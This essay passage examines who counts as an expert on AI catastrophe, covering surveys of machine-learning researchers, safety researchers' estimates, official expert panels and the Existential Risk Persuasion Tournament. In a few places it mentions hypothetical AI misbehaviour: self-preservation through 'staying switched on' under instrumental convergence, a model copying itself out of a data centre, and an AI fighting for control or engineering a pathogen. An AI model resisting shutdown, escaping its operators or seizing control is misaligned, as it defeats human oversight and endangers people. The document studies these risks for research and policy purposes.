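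The models were more accurate than the specialists overall. But both underestimated progress for almost every technology, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past costs nor the specialists' experience reflected. The specialists generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

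Nobody can draw a trend line for an event that has never happened, so this advantage of models over experts may not help in predicting a catastrophe. It could help in predicting some of the developments that might lead to one, such as changes in the cost of computing.

Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI predictions is much weaker evidence about expertise. More than a third of its 95 dated predictions of human-level AI gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. The spreadsheet error that Grace found invalidated their comparisons of experts with non-experts and of new predictions with ones that had already failed. The second comparison would have been misleading even without the error. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it gave a date within 22 years, so the failed predictions were bound to be short-range ones.

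### The 30% claim

The best-known argument for generalists is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. The claim comes from a leak that David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reported in 2013. He wrote that the best forecasters in Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project had beaten the analysts by about that much, and the intelligence agencies never denied it. If the gap is measured in Brier scores, 30% better means, for example, scoring 0.14 instead of 0.20, rather than being right 30% more often.

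Leech and Yagudin reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and called the claim a misconception. The data come from a classified prediction market where analysts traded on many of the questions that the project's volunteers were answering. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The project's best method of combining its volunteers' forecasts was much more accurate than the analysts' market. But when volunteers traded in their own market, they were about as accurate as the analysts. Leech and Yagudin concluded that part of the gap came from the method of combining forecasts rather than from the people making them.

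The project's method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. The last step makes sense because each person has only part of the evidence, so when many people independently lean towards yes, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. Suppose the average is 70%, and events with that average actually happen 84% of the time. Forecasting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.154, and forecasting 84% gives 0.134, which is 13% better without any new information.

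*Crowd Prediction Systems*, which Tetlock and Mellers co-authored, found that small groups of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger groups of ordinary ones, both in markets and in team polls. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, which suggests that a market is not always the worse method. The analysts' market may have done worse because only people with security clearance could join, which left it with too few traders.

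Replies to the review raised a more basic doubt about whether the analysts were acting as experts. Analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so someone who studied the Horn of Africa could end up forecasting the price of the rouble. Participants chose their own questions, and outsiders don't know whether they stayed within their specialties or treated the market as a break from work. Access to secret information may even have hurt their forecasts, because experiments have found that people give such information more weight than public information. Much of the data is still classified.

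The comparison shows that unpaid volunteers with public information could do at least as well as professionals on questions about the next year, but it cannot show that generalists beat specialists in the specialists' own subject.

### A million questions

In October 2026 a team at Tel Aviv University led by Michael Gilead published a much larger test in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The team analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from ten years of questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, though Manifold uses play money. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. The questions covered twelve subjects and ran from a few hours to several years.

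Overall, events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The economist Tabarrok (2026) found this unsurprising in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract is more modest and warns of systematic errors in "highly consequential areas".

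NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that forecasters overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. The first three subjects are the closest to a forecast of danger from a new technology. But a bias averaged over all technology questions is weak evidence about AI, and people have scored the AI forecasts made since 2021 separately.

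Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of sports in which every game has one winner and one loser. A market that gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A market that gives one team in each game a 100% chance, and is wrong 1% of the time, is slightly less well calibrated but far more informative.

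The Brier score captures this difference because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration and resolution are both calculated by grouping forecasts that gave the same probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and depends only on the questions.

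In Decker's example the base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25 for both markets. The first market has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so it scores 0.25. The second has miscalibration of (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001 and resolution of (0.99 − 0.5)² = 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

Gilead's team found that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, and that miscalibration was low throughout. The forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because forecasters got better at telling what would happen from what would not (in Brier's terms, resolution improved).

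### Looking further ahead

This distinction helps explain why long-range forecasts can be honest and still not very useful. Someone who knows little about a distant event can stay calibrated by giving the base rate, but can no longer tell which of the possible events will happen.

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of his experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years out. Kurzweil's 1999 book included predictions for both 2009 and 2019. When a follow-up project assessed the 2019 predictions, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one, compared with about one to one for 2009, though this may simply be because the later predictions were bolder.

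How fast forecasts lose accuracy over time depends on the subject. Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts about computers did well because a known trend continued. Similarly, when Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, they found in 2018 that those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical technology.

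In two tournaments that began in 2020, teams of social scientists predicted how measures such as life satisfaction and political polarisation would change in the United States. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or members of the public, but teams with expertise in the subject they were predicting were more accurate than the other teams.

### How few of these forecasts were about danger

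Kahn and Wiener's list named inventions, Meng and colleagues studied prices, and Arb's scorers dropped every prediction unrelated to technology. Heinlein predicted that humanity would not become extinct, but if he had been wrong, no one would have been alive to score the prediction.

The prediction platforms have some questions about disasters, mostly covering short periods. In May 2026, after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), an article on researchers' doubts about such markets. The 19% figure may have reflected alarming news more than knowledge of the virus.

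The closest thing to a long-range test of experts on danger is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, by Tetlock and colleagues (2023). In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Hazard specialists would hope to have the kind of advantage seen on nuclear weapons, but it appeared on a subject that changes slowly and has a history of similar cases.

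The specialists' advantage also depended on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

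## Who are the candidate experts on AI catastrophe?

The specialists who did well on nuclear proliferation were easy to identify because they had spent years studying how countries acquire the bomb, but nobody has spent that long studying AI catastrophes. The people who claim some authority on AI catastrophes are machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, company leaders and staff, specialists in other hazards, and economists and other social scientists. Each group has part of the relevant knowledge, and each has reasons to favor a higher or lower estimate of the risk.

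### Machine-learning researchers

People who publish research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, know what current methods can do and which obstacles have recently been overcome. Like other insiders, they are more useful for judging whether the technology can be built than for predicting what it would do or how governments would respond. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

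AI researchers' professional habits may lower their estimates of the risk. AI went through several "winters", periods when researchers had a reputation for overpromising. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, says that the field then came to value rigorous results over predictions, and that academics are still a bit more cautious about speculating. That caution is sensible in a journal, but a researcher who declines to speculate about a catastrophe has not shown that it is unlikely.

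The best-known evidence of what these researchers think comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading AI venues. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered payment. About 15% (2,778 people) replied.

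Each respondent received one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, dividing 100% among five long-run outcomes on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
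| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The answers to the first two questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI and being wiped out by it is one way of being wiped out by AI, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The two groups were assigned at random, so they should have been alike. The second estimate was probably higher because naming a way for the disaster to happen made it easier to imagine.

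The answer format also affected the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean for the first question was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The mean for the fourth question was only 9%, even though that question assumed that the machines will exist, which should raise the figure. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment under a milder option, "on balance bad".

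A different format might change the answers far more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions an experiment in which another team first told people the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, since someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which format better captures what people believe.

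Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction questions and the survey's links to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits.

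The two surveys are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry more about disinformation because it is already happening. Grace and colleagues found a similar mix of views, with about 68% of respondents thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones and 86% reporting substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information. Answers to an open-ended question show which risks people think of first, but not how likely they think other risks are.

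### The researchers who did not reply

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers part of this objection well by pointing out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. People with a special interest in the danger therefore did not produce the result.

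This check cannot detect researchers who didn't reply because they found the subject silly. On the fourth question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If the share among people who didn't reply were only ten points lower, at 48%, the share among everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48%, or 49.5%, and the median would drop below 5%.

The survey clearly shows that some serious AI researchers are worried. About a thousand people who had published in leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median answer to the fourth question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but "several per cent, with enormous disagreement" summarises the results better than "5%".

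These figures date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and added a link where people could explain why they were declining to take part. Only twelve did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners viewed the technology's long-term effects favourably, compared with 56% of the experts in a similar Pew Research Center survey.

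### AI safety researchers

Safety researchers study how an AI system might come to act against the people running it, and how to detect or prevent this. They know the arguments for catastrophe, and the objections, better than anyone. Their experiments on current models quickly show whether a test catches a particular kind of misbehaviour, but not what a far more capable system would do.

Many people who work on AI safety and existential risk chose the work because they were already worried, and their jobs exist because other people think the problem is serious. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the 2023 figure from machine-learning researchers. Selection can produce a gap this large without any expertise. At a public Harvard event about AI and extinction, the audience gave a mean of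 50.5% before it began, on a slightly altered version of the first AI Impacts question.

People who know the field also disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, says at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has said 99%.

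### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry cause study?

If most AI researchers are unworried about catastrophe because they have never encountered the arguments for concern, their low estimates deserve less weight. Severin Field examined this possibility in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses.

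Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had done no more than hear of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

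People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. That is a weak correlation, although Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

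The sample also included few safety researchers, the group that matters most here. They made up about 9% of respondents, or ten people at most, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the survey. Many respondents may not have had settled opinions. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

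Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the same correlation would appear if worry led people to read about safety. A third possibility is that some other belief causes both. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. That belief gives people a reason both to worry about AI and to study its safety.

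In an experiment in Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but chance could explain the shift. This is only weak evidence against the view that learning the arguments causes worry, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is much less than studying a field.

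In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe than those who had thought little. So among published machine-learning researchers, neither reading about the subject nor being curious about it seems to make a large difference. The large gap is between these researchers and people who made a career of safety. Choosing a career filters people much more strongly than reading an article does, so the gap probably exists more because worried people choose to study the risk than because studying it makes them worried.

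Self-selection is unlikely to explain all of the concern among people who study AI risk. Most of the biologists who warned about mirror life started out sceptical and changed their minds after looking into it. Researchers could test whether studying AI risk also changes people's minds by allocating places on a long safety course by lottery, then comparing the opinions of winners and losers a year later.

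Even a positive result would not establish that the safety literature persuades people because it is right. People who can define astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than other people do, and a year-long course in it might well make converts. To find out whether the safety literature is different, someone has to examine its arguments.

### Company leaders and staff

People inside AI companies have seen unreleased models and the results of internal tests, and they know how carefully their colleagues follow safety rules. Outsiders can learn these things only from them. This knowledge is most useful for judging what will exist next year and how responsibly a company will handle it.

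The heads of AI companies have reasons both to play down the danger of their products and to play it up. Admitting to danger invites regulation and lawsuits. But a warning that a product could end civilisation advertises its power to investors, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects such warnings in support of a ban. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

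Actions that require a sacrifice from the speaker are better evidence of sincerity than words alone. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks an insider is equally likely to believe in the danger or not. If 60% of believers would give a public warning, but so would 50% of non-believers, a warning raises the listener's estimate that the insider is a believer from 50% to only about 55%. If 2% of believers would resign in protest, but only 0.1% of non-believers, a resignation raises it to about 95%.

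In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon insists that the builders' fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If so, their public statements understate their fears. But Coxon is one witness, and newspapers don't report on the employees who feel no alarm and stay. A resignation also shows only that someone sincerely believes in the danger, and the psychiatrists who wrongly predicted mass neurosis in 1938 were sincere too.

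Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that the total later reached 1,224, including Anthropic's chief executive. Such pacing could slow the signatories' own employers. But they risked little by signing, because the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, and the same limits would bind their employers' competitors.

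Company staff are self-selected, as the glider builders were, because few people join a company to build something they think is impossible. People who think building very powerful AI is reckless will probably also stay away or leave. Those who remain will tend to expect fast progress and find the risk acceptable.

### Specialists in other hazards, and economists

A virologist can judge whether a pathogen designed with AI could cause a pandemic, and a computer-security expert can judge whether a model could copy itself out of a company's data centre. These specialists can help assess how plausible one route to catastrophe is, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to take it, or of routes outside their field.

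Few surveys have asked national security professionals about AI risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AI with roughly human-level general ability within a few years, and that a sizable minority feared AI would escape human control. Their forecasts of when such systems will arrive probably repeat what AI companies and researchers have told them. Their opinions about how rival governments would behave in a crisis deserve more weight. Their profession may push them towards alarm, because officials are usually blamed more for missing a threat than for preparing for one that never comes, as with the Air Staff's bombing estimates.

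Economists study what happens when machines take over tasks, and why firms and countries race each other. They can also work out what the speed of AI progress depends on. In a common simple model, AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles. The size of this effect still has to be measured, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds its own estimates so uncertain that it turns to qualitative arguments. It also treats a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's researchers as probably overstated, which is the kind of check an outsider can usefully make.

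Economists know much less about whether an AI system would obey its owners, and most of their data come from machines that did. This may lead them to expect that society will adapt as it has before. That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that AI is comparable to earlier machines such as looms and tractors. Historians and political scientists know how governments have handled dangerous technologies, but they also have difficulty choosing which past cases to compare with AI.

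### Who is trespassing?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassers are hard to correct because they lack the knowledge they would need to notice what they are missing, and success in their own field adds to their confidence.

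Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of lacking relevant expertise. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues that AI researchers are mostly experts in one branch of their subject, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Field's data partly support both sides, since most machine-learning researchers did not know the safety terms and the safety researchers knew somewhat less about technical machine learning.

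Ballantyne also discusses questions that need evidence and skills from several fields. The risk of AI catastrophe is one, so anyone who gives a single overall probability for it is trespassing on some field outside their own. A machine-learning researcher who says that governments would step in before anything terrible happened makes a claim about politics. A safety researcher who says that an AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus makes a claim about biology, and an economist who says that AI will remain a tool makes one about computer science.

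The charge of trespassing also assumes that the question belongs to somebody's field. Pauling was wrong to overrule doctors because doctors could run trials, and the trials went against him. Nobody has anything like a clinical trial to test whether a system much cleverer than people would turn on them. A safety researcher therefore can't dismiss a critic as a doctor could dismiss Pauling, though the critic still has to know the arguments. A listener can ask which parts of an expert's estimate rest on their own field, and treat the rest as the opinion of a well-informed amateur.

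### How official panels choose experts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the second full edition of a review that began after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 governments and several international bodies nominated an advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes into the text. Bengio's known view gives readers a reason to check how the report treats the sceptics, but it doesn't disqualify him, since anyone eminent enough for the job would have a known view.

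The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members must have outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. The rules require a balance of regions and sexes, allow no more than two members with the same nationality or employer, and exclude UN staff. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel may not consider military uses of AI, which are one of the routes to catastrophe.

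The European Union's AI Act sets up a panel with a narrower job, which includes alerting regulators when a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The European Commission chooses up to 60 people for their scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and must publicly declare their interests.

The UN's disclosure rule would let in a company scientist who declares the affiliation, along with what that person knows about unreleased models. The EU's independence rule keeps out the company's interests but also its knowledge, so the panel depends on what regulators can compel companies to hand over. Independence is worth that loss of knowledge for a body that may have to act against a company.

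Researchers who assemble their own panels face the same choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts over three rounds of questions. Its selection criteria include at least two years of work on AI risk and at least three substantial pieces of work. Only 4% of the participants came from leading AI companies. The experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Requiring people to have worked on AI risk ensures that they know the subject, but also selects for those who thought it worth working on. "Catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction.

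*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on researchers from universities and AI companies, as well as people from governments and civil society. It aimed to record points of broad agreement. That works for a list of research priorities, but it would leave out the probability of catastrophe, on which there is no such agreement.

The UN and EU rules call for expertise, balance and openness about interests, but neither set requires a candidate to have made a forecast that someone could score.

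## Why did AI specialists and superforecasters disagree about catastrophe?

Superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, brought them together with specialists in dangerous technologies for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and offered both groups money to change each other's minds. Hardly anyone changed their mind, and the institute has since tried to find out why.

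### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though a summary it wrote with Hadshar mistakenly swaps the two numbers. The experts had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts looked at applicants' publications and jobs to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled disagreements.

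Participants first made forecasts alone. They next discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they saw what another team had concluded. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, if any. Neither definition covers a future in which AI systems take control but most people survive, which many safety researchers would also call an existential catastrophe.

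The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used the method described earlier, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

### What the two groups forecast

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
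| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

People often confuse the figures for AI with those for all causes. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the all-cause figures of 6% and 1% as the AI extinction figures when speaking from memory in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

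The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the groups' extinction forecasts is nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with AI. Specialists in several kinds of danger, or at least those who joined this tournament, thought the world was more fragile than superforecasters did.

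Superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both groups gave the largest share to AI.

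The published 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause suggest that the gap was not due to luck in who happened to take part. The top of the superforecasters' interval was about twice the bottom, so an interval containing their estimate of 1% can't reach above about 2%. The top of the experts' interval was about three times the bottom, so an interval containing their estimate of 6% can't go below about 2%. This rules out ordinary sampling error but not a bias in which kinds of expert chose to join.

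### The arguments they gave

Each team recorded its members' reasons. People with low estimates of extinction emphasised how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. They pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that some isolated tribes don't depend on the rest of civilisation. They also argued that an AI fighting for control would have little reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea, just as people at war don't try to exterminate raccoons, and that armed forces would fight back while the AI was still trying to secure its factories and mines.

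People with high estimates answered that an AI could design a new pathogen, or that armed forces might give AI systems a role in nuclear strategy and start a war by accident. They expected companies and governments to give AI control of important systems because that would be more efficient. They also argued that if AI improved very quickly, engineers might get only a few chances to correct a system that had the wrong goals.

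The point about remote villages is a good one when the question is extinction. But it has no bearing on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than AI specialists for that outcome too.

Many superforecasters also doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. Enthusiasts had predicted it too early before, and some critics argued that existing methods would need at least one more fundamental breakthrough. A survey after the tournament makes it possible to estimate how much this doubt mattered, because it asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy just as much.

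| Median chance of extinction among people who answered the survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| From any cause by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| From any cause by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming that AGI arrives narrows the gap between the two groups' estimates from about ninefold to sixfold. The comparison is rough, because the later questions did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction and only about twenty AI experts answered. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. Extending the date to 2200 affected the superforecasters' estimates more than the experts', which were then only a little over twice as high.

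### Four months of discussion

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. This is odd if both sides were reasoning well, because someone who learns that a hundred thoughtful people disagree with them should usually move at least a little towards those people's view.

Karger and colleagues think the participants tended to look for evidence that they were already right, which is easier when no result will show that they were wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

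The first observation has an innocent explanation, because anyone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 should give low figures for 2024 and high ones for 2100. Superforecasters were equally safe from embarrassment over their distant forecasts, so if that safety explains the worried participants' forecasts, it should apply to superforecasters too. The second observation does show a real mistake by the worried participants, since they could have learned from the discussion what other people thought.

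Among both experts and superforecasters, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters beat the experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and had often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views.

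### What participants said afterwards

Several participants thought there had been too little real argument to change anyone's mind. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a participant described waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another had wanted to arrange calls.

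Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, published the best-known account. McCluskey thought discussion had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI might go from human ability to far beyond it, but the tournament spread people's attention over 59. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey persuaded this person that the problem might be solvable by pointing to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation.

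McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts, and wondered whether some of the changes in forecasts had been "the blind leading the blind". Another participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Both could be right, because a publication on AI risk was enough to make someone an AI expert for the tournament. Field's survey showed that people who know the literature on AI risk don't always know the technology best.

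The experts were also an unusual selection of specialists. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that devoting months to arguing about the end of the world was normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic, so the academics who agreed to do it would be unusually open to strange ideas. That is plausible but untested. The background material may also have influenced participants, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were 5%.

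The tournament's rules against sharing dangerous information also put some evidence off limits. A biologist who took part believed that new techniques had created ways of killing large numbers of people that the superforecasters hadn't considered, but the rules made these hard to explain. The biologist had little to add on AI, so followed the other participants' forecasts.

The institute's report also went through public peer review, starting with The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). The reviewers asked for more statistical measures and tests. The Unjournal later used an AI model, Claude, to compare the report with the journal version. According to Claude's comparison, some changes might reflect the reviews, but several major suggestions had not been adopted. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the reviewers could be wrong and invited the authors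 to respond.

These complaints are good reasons not to treat the XPT's medians as the considered opinion of AI researchers or of superforecasters. They don't explain as well why nobody changed their forecasts, because the institute ran a second study designed to avoid most of these problems.

### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in which 22 people studied only AI risk. It ran in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical of the danger. The eleven who were concerned about it were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,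 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.
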